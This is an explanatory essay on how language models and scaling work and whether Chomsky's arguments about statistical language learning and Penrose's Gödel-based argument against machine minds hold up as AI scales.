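# Deutsch, Penrose and Chomsky on the limits of AI, and whether their arguments survive scaling

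## What scaling is, and what it would mean for a limit to survive it

David Deutsch, Roger Penrose and Noam Chomsky have each argued that present-day artificial intelligence (AI) lacks something that more data and computing power cannot supply. Chomsky, a linguist whose theory of grammar reshaped his field from the 1950s on, holds that programs which learn statistical regularities from text are the wrong kind of system to acquire or explain a human language. Penrose, a mathematical physicist and Nobel laureate, makes the strongest claim, that no computer, whatever its program, can do what a mind does when it understands mathematics. Deutsch, a physicist who helped found the theory of quantum computing, disagrees with Penrose. He thinks a computer could in principle think as people do, but not by running a program trained to a fixed objective.

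Deutsch, Penrose and Chomsky all worked out the core of their arguments before large language models existed. These models are neural networks that predict the next piece of text, usually with further training to follow instructions and solve problems. Developers have improved them largely by scaling, which means increasing the size of the model, the amount of training data or the computing power, including the computing power used for each answer. If an argument shows that an ability is out of reach at any scale, models should still lack it after all this growth. If they have it, either the argument is flawed or it was about something else.

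### How a language model produces text

A neural network is a long sequence of simple arithmetic operations whose results depend on adjustable numbers called parameters. Nearly all current language models use a design called the transformer. It takes text that has been split into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. The lists then pass through a fixed number of layers, each with two steps. The first step, attention, adds information from earlier positions to the list at each position, so that the list for "it" can include information about the noun "it" refers to. The second step transforms each list separately. After the last layer, the network converts the list for the last token into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The program picks one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

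The parameters start out random, so the network's probabilities are useless at first. During pretraining, a computer runs the network over an enormous body of text, compares its probabilities with the token that came next, and shifts every parameter slightly to make that token more probable. Nobody writes in rules of grammar or facts about the world, but any regularity that helps prediction, from spelling to the usual structure of a proof, can end up in the parameters.

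After pretraining, a network continues text well but does not reliably do what a user asks. Developers therefore add reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, people or programs score the attempts, and training makes the higher-scoring behaviour more likely. In mathematics and programming, a computer can score attempts automatically by checking the answer or running the code. Because this stage trains the model to score well rather than to reproduce human text, the model can find methods that nobody wrote down for it to imitate.

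A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so it does about the same amount of arithmetic for every token, however hard the question. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, count roughly two operations per parameter for each token. Chain of thought, the intermediate text that a model writes before its answer, gets around this restriction. Longer intermediate text gives the model more computation and a place to keep partial results. To answer 347 × 286 at once, the network has to work out the first digit of the product in a single pass through its layers. If it first writes out 69,400, 27,760 and 2,082, those numbers become part of the input to later passes, and it only has to add them.

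The harness is the ordinary software around a model that supplies tools, memory and repeated calls, and it can greatly affect how well the model performs. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results for a model OpenAI released in September 2026, tested on a set of unfamiliar interactive environments. Astra scored 62.7% with a harness that carried forward only the notes the model saved, and 99.9% with one that preserved its internal reasoning state between calls and condensed long histories. The lower score came from the higher reasoning-effort setting, so extra thinking does not explain the gap. Anyone who claims that "a language model" cannot do something therefore has to specify whether they mean the bare network, the network with room to write, or the network with its notes, calculator and proof checker.

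### The scaling law of 2020

The confidence that size would pay came partly from measurement. Kaplan's group, most of it at OpenAI, trained transformers ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion and recorded the loss of each. The loss is the average, over many tokens, of the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next. A perfect predictor would have a loss of zero. When neither data nor model size was the bottleneck, the loss followed a simple formula:

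L(C) = (C₀ / C)^0.05

Here C is the amount of compute used in training and C₀ is a constant fitted to the results. The exponent is small, so the loss falls slowly, but it falls very regularly. Each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the loss by 10^−0.05, or about 0.89, a fall of 11%. With the published constant, one petaflop-day of training (about 8.6 × 10^19 operations) gives a loss of about 2.66, and ten petaflop-days give about 2.37. In terms of perplexity, the exponential of the loss, the model's uncertainty falls from that of an even choice among about 14 tokens to that of an even choice among about 11. Halving the loss takes 2^20, or about a million, times as much compute.

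Kaplan and colleagues found that this relation held across eight orders of magnitude of compute, and that the exact proportions of the network hardly mattered. They also noted that the curve must flatten before it reaches zero.

According to the 2020 fits of the scaling law, a developer with ten times the compute should make the model about 5.4 times larger and use only about 1.9 times the data. Researchers at DeepMind revised this in 2022. They found that parameters and data should grow in equal proportion, by a little over three times each, and that the models of the day were too large for the amount of text they were trained on. Their formula also added a constant for the part of the loss that no amount of scale removes, because human text is not fully predictable. The revision kept the general idea that loss falls smoothly with scale. Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *AI #197*, an issue of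 his AI newsletter, that as late as December 2026 OpenAI published the perplexity of its pretrained models over time and proposed it as a way to follow progress.

A smooth fall in loss does not show which abilities a model has gained, because the loss is an average over every token in the text. Suppose one token in a thousand is a digit that a model can predict only by doing arithmetic. A model that goes from guessing these digits at random to getting them all right lowers its average loss by about 0.002, which is invisible on a loss curve near 2.5. The loss could also fall by much more than that because the model learned more names and turns of phrase, without getting any better at arithmetic.

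The other reason is that many tasks require a long run of correct steps. If a proof takes 20 steps and the model gets each one right 90% of the time, it completes the proof about 12% of the time. If it gets each step right 99% of the time, it completes the proof about 82% of the time. Gradual improvement on each step therefore looks like the sudden arrival of a new ability.

This is a problem for pessimists as well as enthusiasts. In *The wall confronting large language models*, Coveney and Succi (2025) argue from the small exponents that no feasible amount of scaling can make language models reliable enough for science. They compare the loss to the error of a computer simulation. A Monte Carlo simulation, which estimates a quantity from random samples, needs four times the samples to halve its error. With an exponent of 0.1, which they consider generous to language models, halving the loss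 takes about a thousand times the resources. The arithmetic is right, but the step from loss to reliability is weak. Coveney and Succi concede that loss is not an error in the simulation sense and that a lower loss need not mean better predictions. If so, a slow fall in loss cannot show that scaling will fail to make the models reliable.

### What "scaling" has meant since 2024

Until about 2024, scaling mostly meant bigger pretraining runs, and each new generation of OpenAI's GPT models used around a hundred times the training compute of the one before. GPT-5 broke this pattern in August 2025. It was better than GPT-4.5 but probably took less compute to train, according to *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI.

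The explanation is a change in how developers divided compute between pretraining and later training. Most earlier models had used about a hundred times as much compute for pretraining as for all later training. Around September 2024 developers learned to use reinforcement learning to produce "reasoning models", which write long chains of thought before they answer. Epoch AI's rough estimate is that this let a developer cut pretraining tenfold at equal performance. In its illustration, a model with $20 million of pretraining and $2 million of later training performs as well as an earlier one with $200 million and $2 million. The comparison covers only the final training run. If the experiments that led up to that run are included, GPT-5 probably used more compute than GPT-4.5. Epoch also expected the saving to be temporary, because later training would soon be large enough to strain budgets.

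So the compute of the final run is no longer a good proxy for ability. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* is a broader measure that combines many benchmarks, or standard tests, into one scale. Epoch sets the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5 150, and points are meaningful only in such comparisons. GPT-4, released in March 2023, has 126 points in Epoch AI's table of scores. GPT-6 Astra has 166, according to Lee in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. The rise of 40 points in three and a half years is twice the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. Scores shift by a point or so between editions of the index, which is small compared with this rise.

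Two models from the Chinese company DeepSeek allow an unusually clean comparison of how much the new kind of training contributed to the rise. DeepSeek built its reasoning model, R1, on the same pretrained network as its ordinary model, V3, and released the two within a month of each other. V3 scores 133 and R1 scores 140, and Epoch AI's margins of error do not overlap. Across the whole field, Epoch finds that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models, compared with 6 points a year for models without that training.

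The second comparison is less clear than it looks. Epoch AI dates the acceleration to April 2024, five months before the first reasoning models came out. In its scores, the best ordinary models also improved faster after that date, gaining 1.4 points in the 13 months to April 2024 and 10 points in the next 11 months. Reinforcement learning on long chains of thought was a large part of what changed, but probably not all of it.

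A single index also doesn't show which abilities grew. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on tasks from Epoch's own work. None of them, including the two at the top of the index, met Epoch's standard for an employee. A model can evidently score high on tests and still fall short on ordinary office work, so an argument about a particular ability needs evidence about that ability.

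### Turing machines, computability and formal systems

Some limits would hold at every scale for mathematical reasons, and Penrose's argument relies on one of them. The argument uses the idea of a machine that Alan Turing described in 1936. A Turing machine has a tape divided into squares, a head that reads and writes one symbol at a time, and a finite table of rules. At each step, the rule for the current symbol and the machine's current state determines what to write, which way to move and which state to enter next. Given enough tape and time, a Turing machine can carry out any calculation that a modern computer can.

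Something is computable if a Turing machine can produce it by following its rules. Turing proved that some things are not computable. For example, no Turing machine can correctly determine, for every program, whether that program will eventually stop or run for ever. A language model is computable because it consists of additions, multiplications and a few other simple operations on stored numbers, and its random choice of tokens normally comes from a deterministic routine. Making the network larger, training it longer or adding software tools does not change this. If minds do something that no Turing machine can do, scaling will never reproduce it.

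A formal system is a set of axioms and mechanical rules for deriving statements from them. The usual axioms of arithmetic, with the rules of logic, form one. Checking whether a string of symbols is a valid proof means checking each line against the rules, which takes no insight, so a Turing machine can print out everything the system proves, one theorem after another. This is why a theorem about proofs in arithmetic can bear on what computers can do.

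### Limits on performance and claims about understanding

"AI cannot do mathematics" might mean that no program will produce a correct proof of a certain kind. This is a limit on what a system does, and one clear success refutes it. The sentence might also mean that a program that produces the proof has not understood it. This second claim is about what the system is or what goes on inside it, so its defender can accept every success without contradiction. That doesn't make the claim false or empty, but the case for it has to rest on something other than test scores, such as a philosophical argument or a study of how the system reaches its answers.

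Even a limit on performance can be tested only if the task is definite and the answer was not in the training text. The model must also have no more help than the claim allows. For example, a model trained on thousands of times as much text as a child hears can't refute the claim that no statistical learner can pick up grammar from the speech a child hears. If a model succeeds under the right conditions, it refutes the claimed limit for that task, but a failure doesn't confirm the limit, because a larger model might succeed.

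The difficult cases combine the two kinds of claim. A critic may hold that a certain task requires understanding, that machines have none, and that machines will therefore fail at it. If a machine then performs the task, at least one premise is wrong, but the result alone is not enough to tell which. The machine may understand after all, or the task may never have required understanding, as many people concluded about chess. A critic can legitimately choose the second explanation, giving up the prediction but still holding that machines lack understanding. But a critic who does this for one task after another ends up with a claim that no performance could count against, so growing capability no longer tests it.

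## 1956 to 2011: Chomsky's case against statistical models of language

Chomsky's earliest objection to statistical models of language was a claim about performance, and he backed it with a proof. In the early 1950s the leading mathematical model of language came from information theory, which the engineer Claude Shannon had founded in 1948. Shannon treated a speaker as a source that emits one word after another, each with a probability that depends on what came before. Present-day language models also emit one token after another, so whether Chomsky's proof applies to them depends on exactly which devices it covers.

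### What a finite-state device cannot produce

Chomsky (1956), in *Three Models for the Description of Language*, began with the simplest machine that can produce infinitely many sentences, the finite-state device. It has a fixed number of internal states and prints a word each time it follows a permitted route from one state to the next. A device with a few states can print "the man comes" and "the men come". If one route prints "old" and leads back to the state it started from, the device can also print "the old man comes", "the old old man comes" and so on without end. The device's current state is its only memory, so earlier words can affect later ones only through that state.

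One artificial language has the sentences ab, aabb, aaabbb and so on, with n copies of a followed by exactly n copies of b (aⁿbⁿ for short). If a device with k states can print all of them, at least two sentences must put it in the same state just after the last a, because there are infinitely many sentences and only k states. If those two sentences have five a's and eight a's, for example, the device can print eight a's and then, from the shared state, the five b's that complete the shorter sentence. The resulting string is not in the language. So however large k is, a device that prints every sentence of this language also prints strings outside it.

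In *Syntactic Structures* (1957), Chomsky applied the same reasoning to English. "If" goes with "then", "either" goes with "or", and a singular subject takes a singular verb. A clause between the two halves of a pair can contain pairs of its own, as in "If either the man who called is at home or the neighbours are, then someone can let us in." The last pair to open is the first to close, as with brackets. The device therefore has to keep track of which pairs are open as well as how many. Chomsky calculated that m nested dependencies need at least 2^m states, or 1,024 for ten levels and more than a million for twenty.

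Nobody talks in sentences nested twenty deep, and English with a limit on nesting is a finite-state language. Chomsky anticipated this objection and answered that a finite-state grammar of the limited language would be so complicated that it was little better than a list. A phrase-structure grammar, whose rules replace a symbol with a string of other symbols, can generate aⁿbⁿ with one rule that replaces S with ab and another that replaces S with aSb. Using the second rule twice and then the first gives aaabbb. Even in this argument, Chomsky cared about whether a grammar describes a language simply and revealingly, as well as which strings it can produce.

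The proof is correct, but it shows a limit of finite-state devices, not of statistical models in general. Adding probabilities to a finite-state device's routes doesn't remove that limit, and adding them to the rules of a phrase-structure grammar doesn't weaken the grammar. Peter Norvig, a computer scientist at Google, pointed out in *On Chomsky and the Two Cultures of Statistical Learning* (2011) that any grammar without probabilities is a special case of one with them, in which every probability is 0 or 1. Chomsky therefore needed a different argument to rule out all statistical models.

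### "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously"

"Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" and "Furiously sleep ideas green colorless" are both nonsense, but English speakers recognise only the first as grammatical. Chomsky observed that people read the first with the normal intonation of a sentence and the second with a falling tone on every word, like a list. They also find the first easier to learn and recall. He concluded that "grammatical" cannot mean "meaningful". He argued that it cannot mean "statistically likely" either, because presumably neither string, nor any part of one, had ever occurred in English, so any statistical model would have to reject both on identical grounds.

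He had in mind tables of word sequences, which researchers now call n-gram models. Such a model estimates the probability of the next word only from how often it followed the last few words in a sample of text. Using more preceding words makes the output look more like English, largely because the model reproduces longer stretches of the sample. Chomsky denied that this brings the model any closer to a grammar. As the number of preceding words grows, the model excludes more and more grammatical sentences as improbable, yet it still allows vast numbers of ungrammatical ones.

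Norvig illustrates this problem with two sentences, "She never, ever, ever fiddles with electrical equipment" and "I never, ever, ever fiddle with electrical equipment". If "ever" is repeated enough times, the pronoun falls outside any fixed history, and the table can't determine which form of the verb should follow. A finite-state device could handle this case by using separate states for "she" and "I", so a word table is even weaker than the devices in Chomsky's proof.

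The claim about unseen sentences has held up less well. It assumes that a model must give zero probability to anything missing from its sample. Pereira (2000), in *Formal grammar and information theory*, pointed out that this is true only if the model uses raw frequencies as its probabilities, which fits the accidents of the sample too closely. The usual remedy is smoothing, which reserves some probability for events that do not occur in the sample. One of the earliest smoothing methods, devised by Alan Turing and I. J. Good, was published in 1953, four years before *Syntactic Structures*.

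Pereira, then at AT&T's research laboratories, tried Chomsky's pair on a simple model of this better kind. It predicts each word from the single word before it, by way of 16 hidden word classes:

p(y | x) = Σ p(c | x) · p(y | c), summed over the classes c

Here x is the previous word and y the next one. Training adjusts the classes until the model predicts newspaper text well, without anyone labeling them as nouns or verbs. The model can assign "green ideas" a reasonable probability even if the phrase never occurs in the newspapers, because "green" leads to a class of likely next words, and "ideas" is fairly probable in that class because it follows other adjectives. The classes also keep the model small. For 50,000 words, a full table of word pairs has 2.5 billion entries, while a model with 16 classes has about 1.6 million. Pereira found that "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" was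 about 200,000 times more probable than its reversal.

By then the sentence was famous and might have appeared in the newspapers. Norvig therefore repeated the test with a cruder model, without classes, trained on books published between 1800 and 1954. The ratio was still about 10,000 to 1. Sprouse and colleagues (2018), who used three-word sequences, got only about 38 to 1, but they too accept that Chomsky's argument fails for this pair. The ratio depends heavily on the model and the text, but the grammatical sentence was more probable each time.

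So a statistical model can distinguish the two strings. That doesn't show that Pereira's model has a grammar of English, since it looks back only one word and would fail on Norvig's "ever" sentences. Probability also reflects much besides grammar. Manning (2003), in *Probabilistic Syntax*, reports an example from Chomsky's side of the debate: "New York" is more frequent in text than "Dayton, Ohio", but not for any linguistic reason. A fair test of grammar therefore has to compare sentences that differ only in whether they are grammatical. In a 1957 footnote, Chomsky did not rule out a better statistical theory, but said that every proposal he knew of had obvious flaws.

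### What a child could learn from speech

Chomsky's other argument, known as the poverty of the stimulus, is that children know more grammar than the speech they hear could teach them, so part of that knowledge must be innate. His best-known example uses English questions.

To turn "The man is happy" into a question, a speaker moves "is" to the front, giving "Is the man happy?" A child who hears many such questions could infer either that the first "is" moves or that the "is" of the main clause moves. The two rules give the same result for simple sentences but different results for "The man who is tall is happy", where the first "is" belongs to the clause "who is tall". Moving the first "is" gives "Is the man who tall is happy?", which is not English. Moving the "is" of the main clause gives the correct question, "Is the man who is tall happy?"

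The correct rule is structure-dependent, meaning that a speaker can apply it only by grouping the words into phrases. The incorrect rule requires only a left-to-right search and looks simpler. Yet according to Chomsky, children adopt the correct rule without first trying the other, even though they may hardly ever hear a sentence that shows which is right. He inferred that they never consider rules based on word order alone, and that this restriction is innate.

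The decisive sentences may not be so rare. Pereira cites work by the linguist Geoffrey Pullum, who found that examples said to be missing from the input occur with significant frequency. Even if the decisive sentences are rare, the conclusion may not follow. Pereira accepts that any learner that generalises from limited data has to favour some generalisations over others, but he disputes that only a mechanism specific to language could favour the right ones. A general preference for compact descriptions might also do so, for instance, because phrases like "the man who is tall" occur as units throughout the language, and a grammar that treats them as units is shorter. When Pereira wrote, though, nobody had demonstrated this.

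### Gold's theorem

In 1967 E. Mark Gold, who worked on the mathematics of learning, proved a theorem that seemed to settle the matter in favour of innate grammar. Johnson (2004), in *Gold's Theorem and Cognitive Science*, sets out what it assumes:

- A language is a set of finite strings of symbols from a fixed finite alphabet.
- The learner receives an endless sequence of sentences, which Gold called a text. It contains every sentence of the target language at least once and nothing else, so the learner never gets an example marked as ungrammatical.
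- A learner is any function that takes the sentences received so far and returns a guess about the language.
- A learner identifies a language if, on every possible text for it, the guess becomes correct at some point and never changes afterwards. To identify a class of languages, a single learner must do this for each language in the class.

Suppose a class contains an endless series of languages L₁, L₂, L₃ and so on, each with all the sentences of the one before and more. Suppose it also contains L∞, which has exactly the sentences found in those languages. Gold's theorem is that no learner can identify this class.

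The proof uses a chain of languages in which L₁ contains only the string a, L₂ contains a and aa, and Lₙ contains every string of up to n a's. L∞ contains every string of a's. Suppose a learner can identify all the finite languages in the chain. It sees "a" over and over until it guesses L₁, as it eventually must. Then "aa" is mixed in until it guesses L₂, then "aaa" until it guesses L₃, and so on for ever. The resulting text contains every string of a's, so it is a proper text for L∞, but the learner changes its guess infinitely often and so never identifies L∞. If it avoids this by settling on L∞ early, it will fail on one of the finite languages.

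All the languages in this example are finite-state, so the theorem rules out identifying the whole class of finite-state languages, or any class that contains it. Children learn their language even though parents seldom tell them which sentences are ungrammatical. Many cognitive scientists concluded that children must start out with a restricted set of possible languages.

Johnson found misreadings of the theorem among both its critics and its admirers. The theorem does not depend on how complicated a language is, because a learner that always guesses the same language trivially identifies that one. It also applies to learners with biases, since it covers every possible function from sentences to guesses. It is weak as an argument about children because of its standard of success. Gold's learner has unlimited time, but it must arrive at exactly the right language on every text, including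 one arranged to mislead it. A child only has to cope with normal surroundings and end up close enough to what other people speak, though within a few years and, by an estimate Johnson cites, about 4.3 million sentences. Children's success is therefore not evidence that they can do what Gold proved impossible.

Probabilities weaken the theorem further because they let a learner treat the absence of certain sentences as evidence that the language excludes them. Suppose that in L∞ one sentence in eight has more than three letters, and that a learner receives 1,000 sentences, none longer than three letters. If sentences arrive at random with stable probabilities, the chance of this under L∞ is (7/8)^1000, or about 1 in 10^58, so the learner can safely prefer L₃. Under Gold's own assumptions it could not, because a text may contain any number of short sentences before the first longer one.

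In 1969 J. J. Horning proved that a learner can identify probabilistic phrase-structure languages from examples alone, to within an arbitrarily small error. Norvig concludes from this that Gold's theorem doesn't convincingly support the idea of an innate language organ. But Horning's result doesn't show that children learn this way. Pereira notes that it left open how well the learner generalises from a given amount of data, and that searching for a good grammar can take an impractical amount of computation.

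Chomsky was warier of relying on Gold than is suggested by Norvig, who counts him among those who did. Johnson reports that in 1986 Chomsky warned against applying later work in Gold's tradition to his own concerns, because that work dealt with sets of sentences and he was studying a state of the speaker's mind. Johnson replies that the mathematics fits either interpretation.

### Predicting speech and explaining a language faculty

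Chomsky calls the state of a speaker's mind the I-language and the sentences of a public language the E-language. He wanted linguistics to explain the I-language, and he treated what people happen to say as only part of the evidence. On this view, a model could predict speech perfectly and still explain nothing about the mind that produced it.

He made the point in May 2011 at a symposium for the 150th anniversary of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). The psychologist Steven Pinker asked him about the growing use of probability and large amounts of data in AI and cognitive science. According to the transcript in Language Log's *Keynote Panel*, Chomsky answered that there had been some successes and many failures, and that the successes combined statistics with known properties of language. In 1955 he had suggested that listeners might find word boundaries where the next sound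 becomes hard to predict. His former student Charles Yang later showed that in English this method mostly finds syllables. It works much better with the added constraint that each word has one main stress.

Chomsky went on to say that other statistical work succeeded only in a novel sense, by "approximating unanalyzed data". He compared it to filming swarming bees for long enough to predict their next movements better than any bee scientist can. The scientists wouldn't care, because they do experiments to find out how bees communicate. He also said that enough video of the leaves outside his office window would predict what happens there better than the physics department could, but that this wouldn't count as physics.

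Norvig replied that science has always needed accurate description as well as theory, and that predictive success is evidence, though not proof, that a model has got something right. Even Newton's law of gravitation contains a constant that physicists had to estimate from data. Norvig also checked the spelling rule "I before E except after C" against a trillion words of text and found that "cie" is almost three times as common as "cei", because of words like "science" and "species". Dropping "except after C" raises the rule's accuracy from 75% to 79%. He conceded that a larger table of letter sequences would be far more accurate but would give no concise insight into how spelling works.

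His point about listening was stronger. A speaker may know exactly what she wants to say, but her listener receives a noisy signal and has to work out what she most probably meant. If so, probability may belong in a theory of the language faculty itself, not just in a summary of what people say. Chomsky's bee example doesn't address this possibility.

Chomsky was right, however, that prediction is not enough to explain language. A program could predict English perfectly by a method no human brain uses, and greater accuracy would not reveal the human method. That objection will survive any amount of scaling. His poverty-of-the-stimulus argument is more vulnerable, because it includes a claim about what a learner could learn from the available sentences. A program that learned structure-dependent rules from those sentences, with no grammar built in, would undermine that claim even if it worked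 nothing like a child.

### From word tables to neural networks

The objection to word tables does not directly apply to a program of this kind. Norvig calculates that a full table for a vocabulary of 100,000 words and a history of two words has 10^15 entries. He also quotes Chomsky's objection that a child cannot learn the values of 10^9 parameters in a childhood of 10^8 seconds, or about three years. Norvig answers that nobody proposes to learn them one by one, since smoothing sets many of them at once.

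A neural network computes its probabilities for every context from the same parameters instead of looking them up in a table, so training on one sentence also changes its predictions for others. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a context of 1,000 tokens, there are 50,000^1,000 possible contexts, or about 10^4699. A network with a trillion (10^12) parameters could store separate entries for only a minuscule fraction of them. Nearly every long passage it receives is new, so it can predict the next token only by generalising from different passages in its training data.

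This answers the objection that a statistical model can only look up what was in its training data, but it doesn't show that the network will generalise correctly. A network trained on simple questions might move the first "is" just as easily as the right one.

By 2011 no experiment had settled which it would do. The accurate statistical parsers that Pereira described had learned from sentences labelled with a full grammatical analysis, which no child receives. Neural networks had a modest record, and Johnson mentions that the psychologist Jeffrey Elman had found it difficult to train one even on simplified sentences with relative clauses. Nobody had yet shown that a general-purpose learner could acquire anything like the full syntax of English from plain text. Nor did anyone know whether such a learner would need only the few million sentences that a child hears or thousands of times as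 many.

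## 1950 to 1996: Penrose's argument from Gödel's theorem that minds are not computers

Chomsky's proof covered one kind of device and left open whether a better program could learn a language. Penrose's argument is meant to cover every program, including a neural network of any size, because it starts from Kurt Gödel's 1931 theorems about formal systems in general. The proofs of these theorems are beyond dispute, but philosophers and logicians have argued since the 1950s about whether the theorems show anything about human minds.

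### Gödel's two theorems

The theorems apply to any formal system F whose proofs a machine can check and which contains the standard axioms for whole numbers, known as Peano arithmetic. F is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation. For each such F, Gödel showed how to write down a statement about whole numbers, the Gödel sentence G(F). Feferman (1995), in *Penrose's Gödelian Argument*, states the results as follows:

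- First incompleteness theorem: if F is consistent, it does not prove G(F). If F is also ω-consistent, it does not prove the negation of G(F) either. (An ω-consistent system never proves that some number has a property while also proving, for 0, 1, 2 and every other number in turn, that this number lacks it.)
- Second incompleteness theorem: if F is consistent, it does not prove Con(F), the arithmetical statement that F is consistent.

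Building G(F) takes four steps.

1. Give every formula and every proof a number. If "0" has the code 1 and "=" has the code 2, for example, the formula "0 = 0" can have the number 2¹ × 3² × 5¹ = 90. Factorising 90 gives the formula back, so statements about formulas can be rewritten as statements about numbers.
2. Checking a proof is mechanical, so arithmetic contains a formula Proof(x, y) that is true exactly when y is the number of a proof in F of formula number x. "For every y, not Proof(x, y)" then means that formula number x has no proof in F.
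3. G(F) has to apply this formula to its own number. It can't simply contain that number, because writing it in would change the formula and therefore its number. Gödel found a way round this. Take a formula that has a blank and whose number is n, write n into the blank, and let diag(n) be the number of the resulting sentence. Now let A(x) be the formula "For every y, not Proof(diag(x), y)", and let a be the number of A(x).
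4. G(F) is A(a). It means that sentence number diag(a) has no proof in F. But that sentence is the result of writing a into formula number a, which is G(F) itself. So G(F) is true exactly if F does not prove it.

Suppose F is consistent and proves G(F). The proof has some number y. Because checking a proof is mechanical, F can prove that y is the number of a proof of G(F), which amounts to proving the negation of G(F). A consistent system cannot prove both. So if F is consistent, it does not prove G(F), and G(F) is therefore true.

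F can reproduce this reasoning. It proves the conditional "if F is consistent, then G(F)", but it can't prove that F is consistent, since it would then prove G(F). Someone outside the system who wants to be certain of G(F) has to be certain that F is consistent. Most of the dispute is about whether people could be certain that a system that captured their own reasoning was consistent.

Adding G(F) to F as a new axiom doesn't solve the problem, because the enlarged system has a Gödel sentence of its own. Feferman recounts that Turing studied what happens if one keeps adding such axioms, even beyond all the finite stages. Turing showed in 1939 that this eventually yields every true statement that a particular calculation never stops, but no program can carry out the whole series. Penrose calls statements of this kind P-sentences. G(F) is one, because it means that a program which searches for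 a proof of G(F), and stops when it finds one, will run for ever.

### Turing's answer and Lucas's argument

In the 1950 paper that introduced his conversational test for machine intelligence, Turing discussed what he called the mathematical objection. According to this objection, for every machine there are questions it can't answer correctly, whereas people have no such limit. Turing replied that nobody had proved that people have no such limit. He added that people often give wrong answers too, and that finding a question one machine can't answer doesn't show superiority over all machines, since a cleverer one might answer it.

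The Oxford philosopher John Lucas revived the objection in a talk in 1959 and published it in 1961. Lucas argued that he could construct a Gödel sentence for any machine proposed as a model of his mind. The machine could not prove this sentence, but he could see that it was true, so his mind was not that machine. He needed only a separate sentence for each machine, not a single sentence that worked against all of them.

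The weak step is Lucas's claim that he can see the Gödel sentence is true, because this requires knowing that the system is consistent. Koellner (2018), in *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, I*, shows how hard that can be with the example of Peano arithmetic plus one extra axiom, the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unproved conjecture about prime numbers. If the hypothesis is false, a finite calculation can disprove it, and Peano arithmetic can reproduce that calculation, so the enlarged system is inconsistent. If the hypothesis is true, the enlarged system is consistent. Anyone who could tell whether this system was consistent would therefore have settled the hypothesis. Anyone who could tell this for every system would have an ability that no machine has, which is what Lucas set out to prove.

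### Penrose's argument from known soundness

Penrose gave a more careful version in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and defended it at length in *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). Suppose a formal system F captures all the reasoning by which mathematicians establish truths, and that they could know F to be sound. A sound system proves only true statements, so it is consistent. Mathematicians who knew F to be sound would therefore also know that G(F) is true. But F can't prove G(F), so F does not capture all their reasoning after all. Penrose concludes that mathematicians do not rely on any algorithm they could know to be sound.

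The philosopher David Chalmers accepts this conclusion, but points out in *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics* (1995) that it threatens AI only if Penrose can also rule out a sound algorithm that people can't know to be sound. Penrose tried to do so by treating F as a list of axioms and rules. He argued that mathematicians would see that each axiom was true, and would hardly rely on a rule they found dubious. If they could check every axiom and rule, they would know that the whole system was sound.

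Chalmers replies that a program simulating a brain would look nothing like such a list. A result by the logician William Craig guarantees that some set of axioms and rules yields the same statements as the program, but each rule might be as complicated as the program. Chalmers gives neural networks as an example of programs that don't break down into axioms and rules. The point is even stronger for present-day language models, because nobody can tell from inspecting their billions of parameters which mathematical statements they would accept, let alone whether all of those statements are true.

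Scientists might still discover which system a brain runs by studying the brain. Chalmers thinks this would not undermine the AI position, because the scientists would be relying on observation as well as mathematical reasoning. Gödel's theorem doesn't stop a person whose brain runs F from learning through outside evidence that F is consistent. There would be a contradiction only if F's consistency could be proved within F.

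Penrose (1996), replying to Chalmers and eight other commentators, says he had called the unknowable algorithm far-fetched, not impossible. It would have to handle questions beyond the standard axioms of set theory, and such questions did not affect whether our ancestors survived. He finds it more plausible that natural selection favoured a general ability to understand, which people later applied to mathematics. However, a defender of AI can give almost the same explanation by replacing understanding with a general ability to learn. Penrose's objection works best against an algorithm that evolved specifically for mathematics, which few defenders of AI believe in.

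Turing's remark about wrong answers suggests another objection, because Gödel's theorem limits only consistent systems. The computer scientist Drew McDermott raised this objection against Penrose, citing Alfred Kempe's faulty proof of the four-colour theorem, which mathematicians accepted for some time. Penrose answered that mathematicians can correct such mistakes, and that his argument concerns what they could establish in principle. Chalmers doesn't rely on this objection. He finds it implausible that people can recognise true Gödel sentences only because their reasoning is unsound.

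This debate is about what an ideal mathematician could do in principle, though. Koellner points out that such a mathematician knows every truth of elementary logic, and most of those truths have more symbols than there are particles in the observable universe. No human is remotely like this. Even if the ideal mathematician could outdo every machine, a real one might not be able to do so on a problem short enough to finish.

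### What Gödel himself concluded

Gödel claimed less than Lucas or Penrose. In a 1951 lecture he concluded that either the human mind surpasses every finite machine, even in pure mathematics, or some questions about whole-number solutions to equations are absolutely unsolvable, meaning that no proof a human could conceive would ever settle them. Both might be true. To see why at least one must be, suppose that people could in principle prove exactly the statements that some sound system F proves. Then G(F) is true, but no human proof could establish it or its negation. Gödel was convinced that the mind surpasses machines, but he didn't think he could prove it.

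Koellner turns this reasoning into a formal argument. He writes K for the set of statements that an ideal human mind could prove and Fₑ for the set that machine number e can prove. His axioms for K are generous to Penrose. K contains every truth of elementary logic, everything that follows from its members, and no falsehoods, and if the mind can know something, it can also know that it knows it. Gödel's either-or follows from these axioms together with standard ones for arithmetic and truth. The table shows what all these axioms imply about three ways the mind might be a machine. "∃e" means "there is a machine number e such that", and K before a bracket or "∃e" means "the mind can know that".

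| Claim | In symbols | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Some machine proves exactly what the mind can prove | ∃e (K = Fₑ) | No contradiction |
| The mind can know that some machine does this | K ∃e (K = Fₑ) | No contradiction |
| There is a particular machine that the mind can know to do this | ∃e K (K = Fₑ) | Contradiction |

William Reinhardt proved the results in the top and bottom rows, and in 2000 Timothy Carlson proved the harder one in the middle. Under these axioms, people could be Turing machines and even know it, as long as they could not know which one, just as someone can know that one raffle ticket will win without knowing which. The results show that nobody can prove from these axioms that people are not machines, though they don't show that people are machines. The axioms seem to include everything that Lucas and Penrose assumed in their early arguments.

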